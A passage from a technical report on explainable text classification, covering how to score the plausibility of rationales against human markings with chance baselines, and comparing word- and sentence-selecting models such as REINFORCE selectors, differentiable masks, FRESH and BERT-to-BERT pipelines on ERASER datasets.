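| Movie Reviews | 19% | 0.259 |
| e-SNLI | 27% | 0.357 |
| CoS-E | 27% | 0.594 |

In long texts, the AUPRC of a random ranking is roughly the share of tokens that people marked. In short texts it is higher, because a marked token that lands near the top by chance raises the score a lot. With 2 of 10 tokens marked, a random ranking averages 0.37, although the marked share is 0.20. This effect can explain the figure for e-SNLI but not the one for CoS-E, where a text of 28 tokens with 7 marked would give only about 0.33. The CoS-E figure may be higher because the calculation left out the answer options, which are included in the 28 tokens but which workers could not mark. Leaving them out would make the marked share much higher.

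Raw scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable. The best explanation method that DeYoung and colleagues tried had an AUPRC of 0.606 on CoS-E, which is barely better than chance, and 0.506 on Evidence Inference, which is 36 times the chance level. The other two methods did worse than random scores on CoS-E. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by the largest possible improvement over it, as kappa does, gives 0.03 for CoS-E and 0.50 for Evidence Inference.

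Token F1 has the same problem. A typical Telugu comment in X-MuTeST has six words, three of them marked, so an explanation that selects the whole comment has an F1 of 0.67. An explanation that selects six words from a 100-word text and finds four of the six marked words has the same F1.

A random baseline should also select text in the same units as the explanation. Picking two of the example's five sentences at random gives an expected IOU F1 of 0.40 against the sentence reference, if each sentence counts as one span, while picking 40 separate tokens at random almost always gives zero. A sentence-selecting model that had learned nothing would therefore still score well above a random-token baseline.

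Chance levels can differ even between studies of the same dataset. For random scores on the Movie Reviews test set, Brinner and Zarrieß report an AUPRC of 0.316, while DeYoung and colleagues report 0.259. The two teams may have split or shortened the texts differently, so recalculating the baseline is safer than copying it from an earlier paper.

James notes that agreement between people is not a strict upper limit on an explanation's score. An explanation can agree with a majority vote better than individual annotators agree with one another. For a fair comparison, researchers can score each annotator against a reference built from the other annotators' markings, using the same measure as for the model.

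### What to report

Readers can interpret a plausibility score only if the paper states how the researchers calculated it. The details that most affect the result are:

- **The reference:** which version of the dataset they used, whether its markings are exhaustive, how they combined several people's markings, and what they did with texts where nobody marked anything.
- **The texts:** whether they scored all of them or only those that the model classified correctly.
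- **The units:** what the annotators marked, what the model selected, which tokenizer they used, and any conversion between words and sentences.
- **The amount selected:** the average share of text in the explanations and in the reference, and how they chose k.
- **The measure:** precision and recall as well as F1, and for IOU F1 the exact matching rule. They should also say whether they averaged the scores of individual texts or pooled all the tokens, since long texts dominate a pooled score.
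- **The comparisons:** a random baseline with the same units and length, a score for human annotators where the data allow it, and confidence intervals for all of these.

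## Models that select or score words

Researchers can apply soft scoring to almost any trained classifier. Hard selection, where the classifier sees only the chosen words, needs a purpose-built model that is difficult to train.

### Why choosing words is hard to train

Neural networks usually learn by following a gradient. After a prediction, a program calculates how a tiny change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect the error. It then adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error.

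This method fails when the network makes a yes-or-no choice about each word. Suppose a network gives "dull" a score of 0.62 and selects every word that scores above 0.5. Raising the score to 0.63 doesn't change the selection, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero. The error can change only when the score crosses 0.5, and then it jumps. The gradient therefore doesn't show whether to raise or lower the score.

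Trying every selection is also impractical. Each token can be included or left out, so a text of n tokens has 2^n possible selections. The 24-token Victor Hale review has about 16.8 million, and a typical beer review of 145 words has more than 10^43.

### A selector and a classifier

The model that Lei and colleagues published in 2016 is the ancestor of most later ones. It consists of two networks that learn together. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability. A program then draws a random yes or no for each word according to its probability. The resulting list of ones and zeros is called the mask, and the classifier receives only the words with a one. (Papers also call the selector a "generator" or "extractor", and the classifier an "encoder" or "predictor".)

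Nobody shows the model which words to choose. It learns from texts and ratings alone, by reducing this cost:

- cost = prediction error + λ1 × selected words + λ2 × switches

The prediction error is the squared difference between the predicted rating and the reviewer's. A switch is any point where a selected word stands next to an unselected one, so the last term discourages scattered selections. The researcher sets the weights λ1 and λ2, and Lei and colleagues made λ2 twice as large as λ1. For the Victor Hale review, the two penalties would add up as follows:

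| Selection | Words | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "dull", "fall flat" | 3 | 4 | 11 × λ1 |
| "The plot is dull and the jokes fall flat" | 9 | 2 | 13 × λ1 |
| "plot", "dull", "flat" | 3 | 6 | 15 × λ1 |
| The whole review | 24 | 0 | 24 × λ1 |

The penalty for selecting a full sentence is lower than for selecting three isolated words. The penalty is lowest when the model selects no words, and only the prediction error prevents that outcome.

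To train the selector without a gradient through the choice, Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992:

1. The program draws a few masks for a text from the selector's probabilities.
2. The classifier makes a prediction from each masked text, and the program calculates the cost of each mask.
3. The program adjusts the selector so that expensive masks become less probable relative to cheap ones.

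The program estimates the gradient of the expected loss by multiplying each sampled mask's loss by the gradient of the mask's log probability, then averaging the results. This works because the probability of a mask changes smoothly even though the mask itself does not. If the selector raises its probability for "dull" from 0.62 to 0.63, every mask that includes "dull" becomes a little more likely.

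The drawback is noise, because each mask has a single loss for all its words together. If a mask with "dull" and "detective" leads to a good prediction, both words become more likely to be selected, although only "dull" helped. The program needs many samples to distinguish their effects.

Even so, the selected words mostly came from the right sentences. Lei and colleagues reported 96% precision for a beer's appearance and, with 7% of the words selected, 95% for smell and 80% for palate. Reviewers who like a beer's taste tend to like its appearance too, so a model could predict one rating from a sentence about the other. To make the task easier, the researchers trained the model for each aspect on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less closely related. Ordinary training data would not usually be selected this way.

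### Masks with a gradient

In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019), Bastings, Aziz and Titov replaced the yes-or-no draw with one that has a usable gradient. For each word, their selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b. The program then calculates the word's mask value in three steps:

1. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
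2. It stretches the result to a slightly wider range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1.
3. It turns everything below 0 into 0 and everything above 1 into 1.

With a and b both at 0.5, three different draws would give these values:

| Random number u | After step 1 | After step 2 | Mask value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1 |

At these settings, the mask hides the word completely in about 16% of draws, keeps it completely in 21%, and partly hides it in the rest. The randomness comes only from u, so the program can calculate how a small change in a or b would alter a mask value between 0 and 1, which gives the selector a gradient without REINFORCE.

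The formula also gives the exact probability that each word's mask value is zero, and therefore the expected number of selected words. Bastings and colleagues used this to set a target for the share of text selected, such as 13%, and let the program adjust the penalty weight during training until the model met the target. With the older design, researchers had to find suitable weights by trial and error.

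The table compares the precision of this model with that of the researchers' own version of the 2016 design.

| Aspect | Selected | REINFORCE | Differentiable mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.5% | 89.8% |

After training, a word may still have a value between 0 and 1, and the classifier then receives a weakened version of it. For scoring, Bastings and colleagues counted every word with a value above zero as selected. The selection is therefore hard only in that words with a value of zero have no influence on the classifier.

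The Gumbel-softmax trick has since become a more common solution. It adds random noise to the selector's scores and replaces the choice with a smooth approximation. In its "straight-through" form, the classifier receives a true yes-or-no selection and only the gradient comes from the approximation. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) used the trick in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* to make the 2016 model train faster and more steadily. *MIL-BERT* (2026), which presents a classifier for long texts, describes REINFORCE as the method used before Gumbel-softmax became popular.

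### How soft scores are computed

Soft scoring avoids the problem of choosing words because the classifier trains on full texts as usual. The four best-known methods compute each token's score in different ways.

**Attention** weights determine how much each token's internal representation in a transformer, the usual type of language model, draws on each of the other tokens. BERT, a widely used transformer from 2018, places a special marker at the start of the text and classifies the text from the marker's representation, so the weights connecting the marker to the other tokens can serve as scores. But by the later layers, the representation of "dull" also contains information from the words around it, so a high weight does not necessarily mean that "dull" itself mattered.

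**Gradient** scores use the same calculation as training, but apply it to the input instead of the network. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, so the calculation produces one result per number, and the program combines these into a single score for the token.

**Integrated Gradients**, published by Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, scores each token using gradients computed at many points between a blank input and the real one. The scores add up to the change in the output between those two inputs. If the classifier's probability for "negative" were 0.50 for the blank input and 0.95 for a review, the token scores would add up to 0.45.

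**LIME**, published by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, needs no access to the network's internals. It runs the classifier on many copies of the text with random words removed, then fits a formula with one weight per word and uses that weight as the word's score. This is slow, and Mihaila points out that the altered copies can be meaningless and unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

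### Selecting words by another model's scores

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, used soft scores to avoid training a selector and a classifier together. Their method, FRESH, separates the work into steps:

1. Train a model on full texts and calculate an importance score for every token, for example from attention or gradients.
2. Turn the scores into a selection, either the k highest-scoring tokens or the unbroken span of k tokens with the highest total.
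3. Optionally, train a separate extractor to predict these selections.
4. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the selected text.

The scores in FRESH do not need to explain the first model correctly, because the selected words are meant to explain the new classifier, which receives no other text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not explain why these words were selected over others.

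They compared FRESH with the two earlier designs, using BERT-type networks in all three. The table shows each design's F1 for predicting labels, averaged over the labels, using the better of its available versions. AG News is a dataset of news articles sorted by topic.

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | REINFORCE | Differentiable mask | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
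| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

REINFORCE was unpredictable, which the averages don't show. On SST, its scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five runs that differed only in their random seed, while FRESH's scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

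The differentiable mask came last here, although it had beaten REINFORCE in the original study, which used older and smaller networks. Jain and colleagues suggest that blanking out tokens may disrupt transformer training, especially when the lower layers stay fixed, as they did in their experiments. A selector that works with one type of network may therefore fail with another.

These scores measure label prediction. To measure plausibility, the researchers showed people only the selected text from 100 film reviews and asked for the sentiment. People answered correctly 99% of the time with human rationales, 92% with unbroken spans from FRESH and 88% with unbroken spans from the REINFORCE model. They reached 84% with random spans of the same length, so most of the models' success did not require selecting good spans. On MultiRC, the figures were 87% for human rationales, 69% for FRESH's spans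 and 65% for random ones.

Training a separate extractor on the importance scores worked no better than using the scores directly, but the extractor can also learn from human markings.

### Learning from human markings

If people have marked some training texts, selecting words becomes an ordinary classification task with two labels per token, marked and unmarked. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

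- loss for one token = −log(probability that the model gives to the correct label)

If the model predicts a 90% chance that "dull" is marked, and the annotator did mark it, the loss is 0.11. If the model predicts the same chance for "detective", which the annotator did not mark, the loss is 2.30. Because each token has its own error and gradient, training requires neither REINFORCE nor random masks.

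Jain and colleagues added such a loss to both FRESH and the REINFORCE model, with markings for 20%, 50% or all of the training texts. On Evidence Inference, FRESH predicted labels slightly better and the REINFORCE model considerably better, though the REINFORCE model was still erratic. On MultiRC, the markings made no difference to either model.

Most tokens are unmarked, which causes a problem. In the Movie Reviews training texts, a model that called every token unmarked would be right 91% of the time. Mihaila, whose network learned largely from markings written by a language model, used a variant called focal loss:

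- focal loss = −α × (1 − p)² × log(p), where p is the probability given to the correct label

If a model gives one marked word a 0.9 probability of being marked and another only 0.3, the second word's loss is about 11 times the first's under cross-entropy and about 560 times under focal loss. With focal loss, the many easy tokens therefore no longer dominate training.

Mihaila's tiny network estimates the probability that people would mark a token. Its input is 24 attention weights from the last layer of BERT, two from each of the layer's 12 attention heads. One is the weight from the starting marker, [CLS], to the token, and the other is the weight from the token to [CLS]. BERT itself does not change. If people marked any part of a word that BERT splits into pieces, all its pieces count as marked.

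Mihaila tested a network on each of three tasks after training it only on the other two. Its token F1 was 0.40 on SST-2, compared with 0.35 for the best of 13 established methods, and 0.47 on CoLA, compared with 0.36. The comparison slightly favors the network because it could select a different number of tokens in each text, while the other methods had to select a fixed number, such as three per text on SST-2.

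A high plausibility score is the expected result of this kind of training, so it is weak evidence about what the classifier uses.

### Selecting everything or nothing

Selectors trained without human rationales can fail when the penalty on selection length is too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, the model can select the whole text, which makes it an ordinary classifier with no explanation. If it is too strong, selecting nothing gives a lower training loss than a good selection, and the classifier can only guess the most likely label.

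Jain and colleagues found that both the REINFORCE model and the differentiable mask tended to end up at one of these extremes. They had to force both models to select a fixed number of tokens to compare them with FRESH. When Bastings and colleagues gave the REINFORCE model an automatically adjusted penalty, training became unstable, and in some cases the model selected every word.

Newer models usually penalize the distance between the share of words selected and a target share, rather than the length of the selection. If the target is 10%, selecting three words of the Victor Hale review (12.5%) gives a distance of 0.025. Selecting nothing gives 0.10 and selecting everything gives 0.90, so the penalty discourages both extremes. But it controls only how many words the model selects, so the model can still select the wrong ones.

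### Passing the label through arbitrary words

The selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the label and pass it to the classifier through a code in its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. From the Victor Hale review, it would pick only "Victor". The classifier can then predict the label from the word's position alone. Its predictions are correct and the selections are as short as possible, but they don't show why a text is negative or positive.

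Researchers call this label leakage or degeneration. The code develops without anyone designing it, because both networks are trained to make the predictions accurate and any pattern they share helps them do that.

Hard selection guarantees that unselected words have no direct influence on the classifier, and this is often given as the main advantage of hard selection over soft scoring. The guarantee does not cover the selector, so unselected words may still determine the prediction through leakage, by influencing which words are selected.

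Yu and colleagues added a third network to prevent this. It predicts the label from the words that the selector left out, and the selector is trained to make those predictions wrong. If the selector picks only "Victor", the third network still receives "dull" and "fall flat" and will easily classify the review as negative. To prevent that, the selector has to pick the words that are real evidence for the label, such as these.

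They tested this on the appearance ratings of beer reviews, with 10% of the words selected. In one version, the selector also received a label that another classifier had predicted from the full text, which made leakage especially easy.

| Model | Accuracy of labels | Precision of selected words |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| 2016 design with third network | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Selector receives a predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
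| Selector receives a predicted label, with third network | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The most accurate model made the worst selections. Comparing the selections with human markings revealed the leakage, which nobody could have detected from the model's accuracy. For the 2016 design, the third network made little difference when 10% of the words were selected, but it raised recall from 80% to 85% when 20% were selected.

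A related failure, called interlocking, can occur without a code. Early in training, the selector may pick poor words and the classifier may learn to predict from them. Better words would then lead to worse predictions at first, because the classifier has not learned to use them, so training does not push the selector towards them. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, avoid this by training the two networks separately with a genetic search, which tries many candidates and varies the best ones instead of following a gradient.

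### Attempts to repair selectors since 2025

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why selectors go wrong. They trained a classifier on a random 10% of the words in each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training texts, nearly as high as a classifier trained on full reviews. But the classifier trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate when given the same random words, so the words contained little real evidence. The first classifier did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorized its training texts. Still, the experiment shows that a classifier can easily learn to rely on meaningless words, and a selector that learns from this classifier will then select more of them.

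In one of the researchers' examples, a standard selector explained a positive rating with a single full stop. To address this, they add an attacker, another network that selects words which make the classifier give the wrong label. If the classifier has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. The researchers then train the classifier to assign a 50% probability to each label for whatever the attacker selects.

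The attacker might find real evidence, such as a word of praise in a negative review, and so teach the classifier to ignore praise. Liu, Niu and colleagues calculate that the classifier would still associate praise with "positive" at a confidence of at least 75%, because praise is more common in positive reviews, which the classifier is trained to label "positive".

The attacker raised token F1 for beer appearance from 0.49 to 0.58 when the model selected about 10% of the words. People marked about 18% of the words, so even a perfect selection of 10% would score only about 0.71. F1 for the service ratings in a set of hotel reviews rose from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers ran each of these experiments with only one random starting point.

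*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, suggests that the usual gain is smaller. They retested the attacker alongside a new method of their own and averaged five runs with about 15% of the words selected.

| Token F1 | Standard selector | With attacker | New objective | New objective and prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.727 | 0.752 |
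| Beer aroma | 0.658 | 0.676 | 0.687 | 0.713 |
| Hotel service | 0.468 | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.495 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 0.356 | 0.365 | 0.398 | 0.404 |

The new objective addresses a different weakness. Once the classifier is confident, training does little to make the selector find the rest of the evidence. If a restaurant review contains "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", the first half is enough to make the classifier confident, and adding the second half hardly reduces the error. To test this, Liu, Deng and colleagues replaced part of the human rationale with random words from the same text. Once about 60% of the words were real evidence, further evidence reduced the classifier's error only slowly.

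A selector that learns only from prediction error will therefore tend to lose recall against an exhaustive reference, even if training goes well.

Their alternative uses the norm, or overall size, of the classifier's internal representation of the selected text. The norm tends to be large when the text contains features the classifier has learned to use, and close to zero otherwise. In the replacement test, the norm grew faster as the share of real evidence rose. They therefore train the selector to make the norm as large as possible, while the classifier still learns from prediction error. Training the selector on both the norm and prediction error worked best, probably because prediction error is more useful early, when the selector has found little evidence, and the norm is more useful later.

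The gain is clear for beer appearance, where results varied by only about 0.02 between runs. For beer aroma, the standard selector varied by 0.10, so the difference may be due to chance. All these results come from beer and hotel reviews, and the beer markings record only what each sentence is about. Neither paper tested word-level markings such as those in HateXplain.

Larger networks have made the problem worse. A standard selector built on a small recurrent network, an older design, labeled 80% of the beer appearance ratings correctly when it selected about 10% of the words, and its token F1 was 0.49. With BERT, accuracy rose to 92% but F1 fell to 0.25. These figures come from different papers, so the set-ups may not match exactly. The norm objective raised the F1 with BERT to 0.50, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method.

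*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to these models representing different tokens so similarly that the selector can hardly distinguish useful words from useless ones. Its method makes the representations more distinct and uses information from the full text to keep the classifier from adapting to poor selections. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) helps the selector find evidence through knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another that is already trained. The method also uses a Gumbel-softmax selector and a target length.

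## Models that select sentences

A model that selects whole sentences has far fewer options than one that selects words. The Victor Hale review has 24 words in three sentences, so there are about 16.8 million ways to select words from it and eight ways to select sentences. Texts in ERASER's version of FEVER have 12 sentences on average, so if a model may pick only one sentence, a program can try them all.

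These models usually turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence, and then score the vector. Selecting whole sentences keeps together words that depend on one another. For example, from a negative review of *The English Patient*, Zhang and colleagues' model picked a sentence that describes fine acting and beautiful desert photography as the film's only redeeming qualities. A model that selects single words could easily keep the praise and lose "only". The disadvantage of a sentence selector is that it has to include any filler words in the sentences it picks.

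### Texts too long to read at once

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, but texts average 774 tokens in Movie Reviews and 4,761 in Evidence Inference. Raising the limit takes much more computation and memory, because a standard transformer's use of both grows with the square of the text's length.

Reading one sentence at a time avoids the limit, since nearly every sentence is short enough. But the model then lacks the context to identify who "he" is or what "the intervention group" received.

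Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, encoded all the sentences together with BERT, so that each sentence's vector also reflects its context. This brings back the 512-token limit, so for long articles they first picked the passage that best matched the question, using TF-IDF, a formula that gives more weight to words that are frequent in a passage but rare elsewhere. In Evidence Inference, only 51.8% of these passages contained any of the human rationale, so even a perfect selector would have scored zero on the rest.

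For their soft-scoring models, DeYoung and colleagues used GloVe on Evidence Inference and BoolQ because they could not run BERT on the long articles in those datasets. GloVe is an older set of word vectors that represents a word the same way in every context.

### Weighting sentences by their chance of being a rationale

The model that Zhang and colleagues published in 2016 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network that looks for short patterns. It learns from both labels and human rationales, and processes a text in four steps:

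1. It slides small filters over each sentence. Each filter responds to certain sequences of three, four or five words, and the strongest response of every filter goes into the sentence's vector.
2. From this vector, it estimates the probability that the sentence is a rationale for a positive label, a rationale for a negative label, or neither.
3. It multiplies the vector by the higher of the two rationale probabilities and adds up the results for all sentences.
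4. It classifies the text from this sum.

For example, if the three sentences of the Victor Hale review had weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.60, the sentence about the dull plot would count 18 times as much as the one about the detective. Nearly all sentences in the training texts are neutral, so the researchers trained the second step on equal numbers of each kind of sentence.

They compared this model with one that adds up all sentences with equal weight and one that uses attention to learn the weights from labels alone. The table shows how often each model chose the correct label. The first four rows are about possible bias in clinical trials, and the last column shows how often two experts agreed on a sample of them.

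| Task | Equal weights | Attention | Human rationales | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 72.6% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 85.0% |
| Concealed assignment | 72.9% | 73.7% | 76.1% | 80.0% |
| Patients and staff unaware of treatment | 74.2% | 74.3% | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| Outcome assessors unaware of treatment | 63.6% | 63.3% | 69.7% | 83.2% |
| Movie Reviews | 87.1% | 86.7% | 90.4% | – |

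The human rationales helped in every task. The researchers illustrated the explanations with a few examples but did not score them against the human rationales.

They also describe the sentences with the highest probabilities as the ones the model relied on most. This does not quite follow, because the model uses soft scoring, so every sentence contributes to the sum. A trial report has about 300 sentences. If two had a weight of 0.9 each and the others 0.02 each, the others would together have more than three times the weight of those two.

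### Two-stage pipelines

A pipeline makes the selection hard by passing only the chosen sentences to a second network. Lehman, DeYoung and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, built one for Evidence Inference:

1. A program splits the article into sentences and counts a sentence as evidence if it contains any marked token.
2. A small recurrent network turns each sentence into a vector and learns to predict whether it is evidence. In one version, it also receives the question, which names two treatments and an outcome.
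3. A separately trained network predicts the label from the selected sentences and the question.

The selector needs the question because 67% of the articles have several questions with different answers. For example, a drug may have no effect on pain but increase the use of painkillers.

The first results were poor. The table shows F1 for predicting the label, averaged over the three labels, for similar networks with different inputs.

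| What the classifier received with the question | Label F1 |
|---|---|
| Sentences selected by the pipeline | 0.42 |
| Nothing | 0.47 |
| Full article, with attention | 0.51 |
| Full article, with attention first trained on human rationales | 0.52 |
| The human rationale | 0.74 |

The pipeline did worse than a network without access to the article. A similar network reached 0.74 when given the human rationale, so the main problem was the pipeline's sentence selection.

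The selector scored 0.86 on another measure, on which random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ranking of the tokens gets 1. This is close to the 0.92 that Lehman and colleagues give as the maximum for selecting a sentence. But in an article of over 4,000 words, evidence can rank in the top tenth and still have hundreds of irrelevant words ranked above it.

DeYoung and colleagues replaced both networks with BERT. On Evidence Inference, this raised label F1 from 0.47 to 0.71 and token F1 from 0.12 to 0.47.

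In this BERT-to-BERT pipeline, the selector and classifier learn separately, so they cannot develop a code for passing the label through arbitrary words, as jointly trained networks can. However, the selector needs human rationales for training. The classifier also trains on the sentences that people marked rather than those the selector picks, so a bad selection may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

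Another limitation is that the pipeline bases its prediction on the single best sentence, however much evidence the text contains (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020, *Why do you think that?*).

### ERASER's comparison

DeYoung and colleagues compared this pipeline with the word selector that Lei and colleagues designed in 2016. The table shows the versions trained with human rationales.

| Dataset | Token F1, word selector | Token F1, BERT-to-BERT | IOU F1, word selector | IOU F1, BERT-to-BERT |
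|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.285 | 0.145 | 0.124 | 0.075 |
| MultiRC | 0.456 | 0.412 | 0.271 | 0.416 |
| FEVER | 0.234 | 0.812 | 0.218 | 0.835 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.000 | 0.468 | 0.000 | 0.455 |
| BoolQ | 0.000 | 0.134 | 0.000 | 0.052 |
| e-SNLI | 0.692 | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.704 |
| CoS-E | 0.331 | 0.519 | 0.255 | 0.389 |

Only the first two rows of the table come close to directly comparing word selection with sentence selection. For FEVER, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, the word selector used GloVe because the researchers lacked the computing power to run it with BERT on these larger datasets.

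On FEVER, their results for the older pipeline, which also used GloVe, help separate the two effects. Its token F1 was 0.523, about halfway between the word selector's 0.234 and BERT-to-BERT's 0.812, so roughly half the gap disappears when both models use GloVe. The other half may come from granularity, but also from REINFORCE, the less stable method used to train the word selector.

Both models select words in the rows for e-SNLI and CoS-E, so these rows do not compare word-level with sentence-level selection. The texts in these datasets have only one or two sentences, so selecting a sentence would explain little. The researchers therefore rebuilt the pipeline's first stage as a token classifier.

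On MultiRC, which model scores higher depends on the measure. The word selector found slightly more of the marked text relative to what it selected, but probably in scattered pieces that rarely matched a full marked sentence. The pipeline selects one full sentence, which matches well when it is the right one. But every question has at least two marked sentences, so a model that always picked one correct sentence would average a token F1 of about 0.61 if all sentences were equally long. This report calculated that figure from the counts that Glockner and colleagues give.

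### The best possible score on Movie Reviews

Selecting whole sentences also limits the pipeline on Movie Reviews, but it explains only a small part of the 0.145. This report's own estimate, below, uses the exhaustive markings, which have about 12 spans per review and about 13 tokens per span, or about 156 tokens in total. A sentence has about 21 tokens, and the estimate assumes that each span lies in a different sentence.

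| Selection | Tokens selected | Marked tokens found | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 sentences with a marked span | 252 | 156 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| One of these sentences | 21 | 13 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The whole review | 774 | 156 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

A perfect sentence selector would score about 0.76, so the filler in the sentences lowers the maximum score by about a quarter. With the original markings, whose spans have about eight tokens, the maximum would be 0.55. Spans that share a sentence would raise these maximums and spans that cross a sentence boundary would lower them, but hardly enough to explain a score of 0.145.

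Selecting only one sentence causes the larger loss. Even a good choice then has a token F1 of about 0.15, almost exactly what the pipeline achieved. Glockner and colleagues scored the same pipeline by sentence and found a precision of 0.88, so it usually picked a sentence that contained marked text.

The word selector's score of 0.285 is also weak, since selecting the whole review would score about 0.34 (Paranjape and colleagues measured 0.351). When DeYoung and colleagues trained the word selector without human rationales, its token F1 was 0.322 and its IOU F1 was only 0.012. It may have kept nearly the whole text, which would give similar scores.

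### Selecting sentences without human markings

With so few options, a model can learn to select sentences from labels alone by testing each one. Glockner and colleagues have BERT read every sentence separately, together with the claim or question if there is one, and predict the label from it. The model's confidence in each prediction determines the sentence's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Training reduces this cost:

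- cost = sum over all sentences of (weight × prediction error)

Suppose the model gives the correct label, "negative", a probability of 0.50 from the first sentence of the Victor Hale review, 0.95 from the second and 0.80 from the third. The errors are 0.69, 0.05 and 0.22. With weights of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, the weighted error is 0.23. Shifting the weights to 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15 lowers it to 0.11, so the model learns to give the most weight to the most useful sentence. The weights must sum to 1, so the model cannot lower the error by giving every sentence a weight near zero.

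After training, the model uses the sentence with the highest confidence for both the explanation and the prediction. It processes this sentence without the rest of the text, so the sentence's representation cannot contain hidden information from the other sentences. Those sentences affect the result only through the comparison of confidence scores.

Paranjape and colleagues train a selector and a classifier together, using the Gumbel-softmax trick, and can select several sentences. Their selector gives each sentence a probability p of selection. The researcher chooses a target share π, and the cost includes a penalty for departing from it:

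- penalty for one sentence = p × log(p ÷ π) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − π))

If π is 0.2, the penalty is zero for a probability of 0.2, 1.15 for 0.9 and 0.15 for 0.02. The selector should therefore become confident about a sentence only if doing so improves the classifier's prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

This controls length well. With a target of 20% on BoolQ, the model selected 22% of the sentences, while a model penalized only for exceeding the target selected just 4%. But the researchers chose the target that gave the best IOU F1 on validation texts, so they did use some human rationales.

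The table compares the token F1 of these models. Glockner and colleagues' model selects one sentence here.

| Method | Training texts with human rationales | FEVER | MultiRC | Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | – | 0.337 | 0.291 | 0.351 |
| Paranjape and colleagues | None | 0.427 | 0.249 | 0.275 |
| Paranjape and colleagues | 25% | 0.639 | 0.540 | 0.282 |
| Glockner and colleagues | None | 0.737 | 0.209 | 0.078 |
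| Glockner and colleagues | All | 0.851 | 0.450 | 0.153 |
| BERT-to-BERT | All | 0.812 | 0.412 | 0.145 |

Trying each sentence works very well on FEVER, where one sentence is nearly always enough. Glockner and colleagues' model, trained without human rationales, came fairly close to the pipeline in token F1 and predicted labels slightly better.

The model was unstable on MultiRC, and in one of three training runs it never selected a sentence that people had marked. In the best run, it selected a marked sentence 79% of the time when it correctly accepted an answer, but only 36% of the time when it correctly rejected one. The model can reject an answer because nothing in the text supports it, so it can be correct without selecting a marked sentence.

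The model failed on Movie Reviews, where its label F1 was 0.53, compared with 0.90 for ordinary BERT. Reviews often discuss both good and bad points. In one negative review, the reviewer praises the actors and a subplot for four sentences before writing that the film "ultimately fails". A model that processes each sentence alone cannot identify which one gives the overall verdict.

Paranjape and colleagues' model reads the sentences together, but its score on the reviews is not much better than chance. It selected 40% of the sentences. If about 20% of the text is marked, a random selection of that size would have a token F1 of about 0.27.

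### Recent models for long documents

Researchers still build two-stage pipelines for long texts. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) trains a small model to find sentences that support particular features of a case, using labels from an ensemble of other models instead of from humans. A separate classifier then receives these sentences either alone or with the full report, to test whether the sentences are enough on their own.

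*Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification* (2025) uses a BERT model to select sentences from papers about the impact of species. The model's input also includes the three sentences before and after each candidate, so that no sentence is evaluated in isolation. The researchers tried several sources of training labels, including a language model's rating of each sentence and the change in a classifier's output when the sentence was removed.

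*Improving the Efficiency of Long Document Classification using Sentence Ranking Approach* (2025) uses a method that needs less computation, ranking sentences by the sum of their words' TF-IDF scores. The ranking does not depend on the label, so it shortens the text rather than explaining the prediction.

*MIL-BERT* selects from overlapping windows of text, usually 256 tokens long, instead of sentences. It first processes every window without storing the information needed for training, and selects the highest-scoring window for each possible label. It then processes only the selected windows again and trains on them. Memory use therefore depends on the number of selected windows rather than the length of the text, and the model can handle nearly a million tokens.

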